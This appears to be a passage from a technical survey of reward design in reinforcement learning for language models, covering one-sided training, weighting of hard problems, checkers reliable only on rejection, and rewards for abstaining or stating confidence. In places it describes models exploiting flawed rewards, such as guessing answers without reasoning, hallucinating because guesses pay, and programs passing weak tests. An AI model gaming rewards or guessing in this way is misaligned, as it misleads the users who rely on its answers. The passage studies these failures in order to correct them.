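Other models did worse without that small reward. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the one-sided training on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and compared it with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that learns from both right and wrong answers.

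On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Zhu's group had used, training on only right answers or only wrong answers improved the model, but less than DAPO did. The exception was pass@32, where training on only wrong answers kept up with DAPO. On a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, both kinds of one-sided training made the model worse, and increasingly so as training went on.

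Qwen3-8B-Base, a model previously trained only to predict text, failed in different ways when trained on only right answers and on only wrong ones. With right answers only, its reward dropped sharply and later recovered, because the model had learned to guess the result without working it out. With wrong answers only, its reward went up and down without lasting progress, and the model ended up writing garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to penalties repeatedly moving probability from likely tokens to all the others. Each penalty makes any one nonsensical token only slightly more likely, but the increases add up over many tokens and many penalties.

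They agree with Zhu's group about the direction of each effect. Training on right answers lowered entropy and shortened the model's answers, while training on wrong answers kept entropy up and lengthened them. The model trained on wrong answers also did better on new problems than its training reward suggested.

Tang and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either the positive or the negative advantages multiplied by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Only the ratio between the two weights affected training, much as with unequal learning rates in simpler agents. The best results came from giving positive advantages half the weight of negative ones.

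That ratio of 0.5 looks far milder than the 0.1 in Weighted-REINFORCE, and the gap is even larger when most answers are wrong. Group-normalised advantages start out balanced, so a ratio of 0.5 always makes the total push from wrong answers twice that from right ones. Weighted-REINFORCE uses raw marks, so its emphasis on mistakes fades as the model improves. With two right answers in eight, the totals for right and wrong answers are 0.2 and 6, a ratio of 1 to 30. With six right, they are 0.6 and 2, a ratio of about 1 to 3.

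Weighted-REINFORCE still did slightly better than DAPO on all three models in the same study, by about one point on average over five tests. The tests included science questions and programming, though all the training problems were mathematical. A finer adjustment, which gives extra weight early in training to unlikely tokens in right answers and likely tokens in wrong ones, added another two to three points. Both adjustments raise entropy, so the effect of a reward or penalty on diversity also depends on how likely the token was.

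### Giving hard problems more weight

GRPO also gives some problems more influence on the model than others. A problem's overall influence is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is again the share of right answers. This expression equals 0.5 when half the answers are right, 0.24 when one in 16 is, and zero when none are.

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tried giving hard problems more weight. In their simplest version, Linear-R, a right answer gets an advantage of (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of answers to the problem that are right, and a wrong answer always gets −1. The problem's influence on training is then 1 − p, so a group with no right answers still contributes.

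This helped models that started with almost no skill. Qwen2.5-3B began at about 2.5% on arithmetic puzzles and reached about 80% with Linear-R, compared with 74% for GRPO. The gap opened late in training, when GRPO had levelled off but many hard problems remained. With Llama-3.1-8B on primary-school word problems, a related weighting gave a slight advantage. The weighting made no meaningful difference in two other experiments, where the models had already learned to reason from examples.

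The theory in the same paper suggests why. In a simplified model of training, GRPO's weighting needs the fewest updates to reach a given success rate. But when the success rate p is low, the model has to write about 1/p answers to get one right, and writing them takes most of the compute. When that compute is counted, the fastest weighting gives more weight to hard problems.

Plyusov and colleagues also studied this imbalance, asking what happens to unusual solutions when a problem is mostly solved. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time, and 2% of its answers use a rare but correct method. The model becomes less likely to use that method when it learns from a group that contains both right and wrong answers but no example of the rare method. By their formula, that happens in 48% of groups of two, 84% of groups of eight, 52% of groups of 32 and 8% of groups of 128. In groups of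 two, the answers are often both right or both wrong, so the model learns nothing from them, while very large groups usually include the rare method.

Their results with Qwen2.5-7B followed the same curve. Averaged over six maths tests, pass@256 was 75.0% with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies all the advantages in a group by (1 − p)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5 (here γ isn't a discount factor). This reduces the influence of problems that the model mostly solves. With groups of eight, it raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. The tests covered three models (one a Llama model) and three algorithms, and pass@256 also rose in every other combination.

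The untrained Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 70.5%, so F-GRPO prevented a loss but brought no gain with 256 tries. On tests unlike the training problems, the model trained with F-GRPO still scored 63.3%, below the untrained model's 70.7%.

The table compares the methods for a group of eight answers. Each pair gives the advantage, or the unnormalised mark, for a right answer first and a wrong answer second.

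| Method | Two right | Six right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.58, −1.73 | 0 |
| Wrong answers only | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | −1 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 0.1, −1 | 0.1, −1 | −1 |
| Linear-R | 3, −1 | 0.33, −1 | −1 |
| F-GRPO | 1.50, −0.50 | 0.29, −0.87 | 0 |

### Checkers that are reliable only when they reject

All these methods assume that the checker is right. Often it is right only about failures. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a handful of tests may fail on the next. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this imbalance on answers from Qwen3-4B before training:

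| Task | Checker | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and rule checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | The model itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

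On TACO, nearly two thirds of the rewards meant for correct programs would go to incorrect ones. GRPO would then make faulty programs that passed the tests more likely. This is a second reason, separate from diversity, to learn mainly from penalties.

Their method, NOPO, uses only the rejected answers and limits the penalties in two ways. The first limit depends on how far the model has already moved away from an answer. The strength of the penalty is

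2σ(β × log(present probability/original probability))

where σ is the sigmoid and β is a constant. It is 1 at the start. With β = 1, it drops to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, so the model doesn't keep pushing against mistakes it has nearly abandoned. The second limit multiplies the penalties by the share of the group that the checker accepted. With two accepted answers in eight, the factor is 0.25, and with none it is 0. Accepted answers therefore earn no reward, but they do indicate that the model has something better to turn to.

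Qwen3-4B's average pass@16 across five programming, logic and maths tests rose from 46.9% to 52.9% with NOPO, 50.7% with Weighted-REINFORCE and 48.9% with GRPO. The three methods ranked in the same order on Qwen3-8B. GRPO beat NOPO only on OlympiadBench with Qwen3-8B, where the model's self-checks caught only 9% of its wrong answers and so left few penalties to learn from.

The average hides a large trade-off. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests:

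| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

Someone who wants one program and will use whatever comes out is much better off with GRPO, despite its faulty rewards. NOPO does better when the model can try many times, but the user then has to find the correct program among hundreds, and the only available checker also accepts wrong ones. The pass@512 figures come from complete checks that such a user wouldn't have.

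### Beyond mathematics and small models

Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that learning from mistakes works outside mathematics. The model they trained on CodeContests with NOPO also improved on three other programming tests, averaging 29.5% at pass@16, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model.

That result came from training with limited penalties. Qwen3-4B trained on TACO with plain penalties for wrong answers did worse than NOPO, both on TACO and on other programming tests. Together with the garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base and the decline that Zhu's group saw after hundreds of updates, this suggests that training on wrong answers alone is a poor choice for long runs. A small reward for right answers and a limit on the penalties both help.

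Findings differ on whether to train on problems for which every answer is wrong. NOPO ignores them because there is no better answer to shift probability towards when the wrong ones are penalised. Heckel and colleagues found that ignoring them made a similar weighting less stable and less accurate on arithmetic puzzles. But on word problems, where their model initially got 1.3% right, they had to ignore those with only wrong answers for the first 50 to 100 updates to keep them from dominating training. Such problems may therefore help training when they are a minority but harm it when they are the majority, though none of these studies varied their share directly.

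The models in these experiments all have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, so the results provide little evidence about much larger commercial models. Every test of training on wrong answers alone used a Qwen model or one built on Qwen. Heckel and colleagues avoided Qwen for their MATH experiment because earlier research had found that Qwen's scores on MATH improve even with random or incorrect rewards. That finding makes the improvement over the untrained model weaker evidence of what the model learned from the penalties, but it can't explain why training on only right answers and training on only wrong answers had such different effects on the same Qwen model.

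A larger model might cope better with penalties, since its second and third choices are more likely to be good. Penalties could be harder to use on long tasks, such as searching the web or working through a programming project, which Tang and colleagues didn't test. If an agent takes 200 steps and makes one fatal mistake, a single −1 at the end also penalises the other 199 steps.

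## A neutral zero for "I don't know"

A checker that marks every answer right or wrong counts "I don't know", an *abstention*, as wrong because it doesn't match the solution. On questions of fact, this pushes a model to state names and dates it has no grounds for. Several research groups have therefore added a third mark for abstaining, usually 0.

### Why two marks teach guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Guessing was still the best policy under the usual marking, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a guess has an expected mark of about 0.003, while "I don't know" gets 0. Changing the marks to +1 and −1 doesn't help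 if "I don't know" still gets the same mark as a wrong answer.

However little the model knows, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected mark than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues also show that some errors come merely from learning to predict text, not from these marks. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Later training could teach the model to withhold such answers, but two-valued marks give it no reason to.

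The same problem affects the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale from 1 to 10, but an abstention may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. In May 2026, *Nature* published a later version of the paper under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

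OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is two percentage points ahead on accuracy, but it would fall behind if the scoring deducted even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer.

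### Putting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target, t, in the question itself. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

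A designer who wants the 90% target but has to keep rewards between −1 and 1 can divide them all by 9, which gives +0.11 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The designer can also keep +1 and −1 for correct and wrong answers and raise the reward for abstaining to 2t − 1, or 0.8. GRPO treats the two sets of rewards identically.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty for wrong answers so that one model can adapt to any penalty. Without that information, no single model does best at every penalty, because high penalties favor cautious models and low ones favor bold models. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also told test-takers about a penalty for wrong answers.

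### Varying the mark for "I don't know"

With marks of +1 for right, r for abstaining and −1 for wrong, the break-even formula for risky actions says that a model should answer when its chance of being right, p, satisfies

p > (1 + r)/2.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, provide data to compare with this. They used GRPO to train two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four options, and the researchers added "I Don't Know" as a fifth. The prompt told the models to answer only if certain and didn't mention the marks. These are the results as percentages of the test questions:

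| r | Answer if p is above | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 | 6 | 78 | 55.7 | 27 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48 | 10.3 | 41 |

The direction of the effect matches the formula's prediction. The lowest threshold, 0.25, is also the chance that a blind guess among four options is correct, so at r = −0.5 abstaining gives no more reward on average than guessing. After training at that setting, neither model abstained, though both had abstained on about 7% of questions before.

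How fast abstention should rise depends on how many questions fall between one threshold and the next, which the researchers didn't measure. In the table, Qwen's right answers fell by 7.7 points and its wrong ones by 16.7 between r = 0 and r = 0.3. If the two versions otherwise answered alike, Qwen had been right on roughly 32% of the questions it stopped answering. This is well below one half, so the version trained with r = 0 was still answering many questions it should have skipped.

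Granite lost little reward when it stopped answering. With r = 0.3, a model that always abstains earns 0.30 per question. Scored the same way, the Granite trained with r = 0 would earn 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.78 × 0.3, or 0.32, because it knows too little medicine to gain much by answering. Qwen would have lost more by always abstaining, since it earned 0.50 with its mixture of answers and abstentions.

Only the large differences in this table are reliable. The test set had about 100 questions, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The training also seems to have worked poorly. Before training, Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong with the fifth option available, an average reward of 0.38 per question at r = 0. After training with r = 0, it averaged 0.29. The untrained model also scored higher at r = −0.25 and −0.5.

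The third reward value, for abstaining, had no visible effect on open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems. At that rate, a group of eight answers contains an abstention on about one problem in 400, so the algorithm almost never has one to reward. Agents that never find the treasure in Pitfall fail to learn its value for the same reason. After training with r = −0.25, Granite got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained.

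Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by teaching abstention first. They trained Granite to imitate example answers, with a random 30% of the solutions replaced by "I don't know". After further training with r = −0.5, the model got 35% of the maths problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They point out that it made half as many errors as the untrained model. But the model that never abstained got 31 percentage points more right and only 8 points more wrong, so the abstaining model is preferable only if a wrong answer is about four times as bad as a right answer is good.

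In another version, they replaced solutions with abstentions for the problems the original model had got wrong, rather than for problems chosen at random. This turned about 60% of the examples into abstentions. With r = 0, the model still abstained on 96% of the maths problems after reinforcement learning.

### Why zero isn't neutral within a group

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward before updating the model, so an abstention with a reward of 0 can still become more or less likely. The table shows the advantages in groups of eight answers to one question, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1.

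| Group | Average mark | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.75 | | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 right, 2 abstentions | +0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 | |
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.50 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3 right, 1 wrong, 4 abstentions | +0.25 | +1.13 | −0.38 | −1.89 |
| 8 abstentions | 0 | | 0 | |

Abstaining has a positive advantage, and so becomes more likely, when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. It becomes less likely when the reverse is true. This is the break-even rule with a threshold of one half, using the group's other answers to estimate p. If abstaining earns a reward r other than zero, the advantage changes sign where the share of right answers among the attempts equals (1 + r)/2.

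The size of the abstention reward r makes a difference only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, an r of −0.9 gives the same advantages after normalisation as an r of +0.5. The same is true of groups with only right answers and abstentions.

### TruthRL's three marks

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested marks of +1, 0 and −1 on larger models, with a two-valued version for comparison that gave −1 to abstentions as well as to wrong answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, both with and without retrieved documents to consult. Another language model judged the answers. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents:

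| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% |
| Two marks | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three marks | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Compared with two marks, using three lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and the error rate by 20.1 points. If both models could answer about the same number of questions correctly, the one with three marks would have been right on about 16% of the questions it gave up. It is the better model whenever the penalty for an error is more than about a fifth of the reward for a right answer.

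The loss of accuracy was larger when averaged over CRAG and three other tests, all with documents. Accuracy was 44.4% with three marks and 52.2% with two, while errors were 18.8% and 47.7%. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with three marks abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with two got nearly all of them wrong.

During training, abstentions became more common in groups with no right answer and less common in groups with at least one, as the arithmetic suggests. The researchers describe every group with a right answer as discouraging abstention, which isn't quite accurate, because abstaining still has a positive advantage in a group with one right answer and five wrong ones.

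They varied r too, again for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| r | Answer if p is above | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Abstention rises here by less than 20 points, even though r covers a wider range than the one that took Granite from 0% to 100%. When r rose from 0 to 0.5, the model abstained on another 9.7% of the questions. It had been getting about 63% of those right, which is between the two thresholds, as it should be. Of the questions it gave up when r rose from −0.5 to 0, it had been getting only 13% right, so at r = −0.5 it was still attempting questions that even the lowest threshold rules out.

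Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best mark for abstaining, but they measure performance as right answers minus wrong ones, which already values an abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth half a right answer to the user, the model trained with r = 0.5 scores higher, with 51.6 points against 49.2. A hospital and a quiz app could reasonably choose different values for an abstention.

In another variation, the researchers tried to identify in advance what the model didn't know. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, labelled the question unknown if none was right, and gave +1 for abstaining on unknown questions. Combining this with three marks lowered the score from 37.2 to 32.7. The researchers suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

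### When a model learns only to abstain

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that the same three fixed marks can fail badly. They trained the same two models on factual questions from NaturalQuestions, with no documents to consult. Abstention rose quickly at the start of training, and accuracy dropped. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

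The researchers call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to the mix of groups early in training. Most groups that combined abstentions with other answers contained no correct ones. In those groups, lowering r can't weaken the push towards abstaining as long as r stays above the reward for a wrong answer. Llama initially answered 38.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 48.8% on CRAG with documents, which may be why Wei and colleagues saw no such collapse.

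KARL sets the marks by whether any answer in the group is right. If at least one is, a right answer gets +1 and a wrong answer or an abstention gets −1. If none is, an abstention gets +1 and a wrong answer gets −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use these marks. The other half give 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so on those questions a group with no right answer produces no change. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent marks.

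These are the results for Llama on NaturalQuestions:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Two marks | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Three fixed marks | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Group-dependent marks from the start | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Only two marks in the first stage | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% |

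The group-dependent marks do little by themselves, as expected, since they give the same advantages as the fixed marks in the groups that cause the trap. Most of KARL's improvement must come from using two-valued marks on half of the early questions, which lets the model learn more answers before it learns to abstain. When all the early questions use two-valued marks, the model stops abstaining entirely, so the second stage has no abstentions to reward, as with Granite on mathematics.

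Whether KARL's model is better than one trained with three fixed rewards depends on how heavily errors count. On NaturalQuestions, with one of the two models tested, KARL got 7.8 points more right and 5.2 points more wrong, so it is ahead only if an error counts less than 1.5 times as much as a right answer. With the other model, Qwen, the fixed rewards did better on that test, scoring 6.8 to KARL's 2.1 when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. KARL scored higher by this measure on three other tests with both models.

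Gao and colleagues report a different score, which gives more weight to errors when a model answers often and to right answers when it abstains often. On that score, KARL won seven of the eight comparisons against three fixed marks.

KARL's rule also encourages guesses that are unlikely to be right. If the model attempts a question in all eight answers of a group and is right 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one answer is right. When that happens, the marks discourage abstaining on a question the model usually gets wrong.

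### Rewarding an honest percentage

A model could also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide what to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this. It writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities.

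This reward stays between −1 and 1 without clipping. At full confidence, a right answer gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1. At zero confidence, the reward is now a neutral 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. At a confidence of 0.5, a right answer gets 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25.

If the answer's chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best to state its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model also does best to give its most likely answer. Both parts of the reward are necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer that was certain to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and receive a perfect score.

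The bound matters here as well. Another common way to grade probabilities takes the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which has no lower limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. By this calculation, the deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

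Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs, so that some questions had no answer in the text. Accuracy was 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with an ordinary reward of 1 or 0. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one. (The second number is about what a model gets if it claims near certainty every time and is right 63% of the time.)

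Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning about uncertainty requested in the prompt. With the ordinary reward, the same prompt reduced the model's gap only to 0.34. The model with the new reward had a gap of only 0.09 even without that reasoning.

A small gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't mean users can tell good answers from bad. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% has no gap, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. On HotpotQA, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On mathematics the figure was 67%, and a separate network trained to judge the ordinary model's answers reached 78%. That approach requires training and running two large models.

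The confidence was also less accurate on unfamiliar tests. Across six of them, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the ordinary reward and 0.40 before training. A user who wants to act only on answers with a 90% chance of being right couldn't rely on the stated confidence to identify them.

An advantage of stated confidence over a fixed score for abstaining is that users can choose the threshold after training. With the same model, a doctor can ignore any answer below 95% confidence and a quiz player can use every answer. Neither *TruthRL* nor *Beyond Binary Rewards* compares the two approaches on the same model and questions, so it isn't clear which one removes more errors for a given loss of right answers.

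*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers at once. Given a patient's symptoms, the model might answer tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. It receives a point for each correct diagnosis, minus the average squared error of the confidences, so the total for three diagnoses can reach 3. On a medical test where several diagnoses could be correct, a list of three contained 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 from running a single-answer model three times. The list also took less than half as much text. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-answer model, so the single-answer model is still better for someone who wants one best guess.
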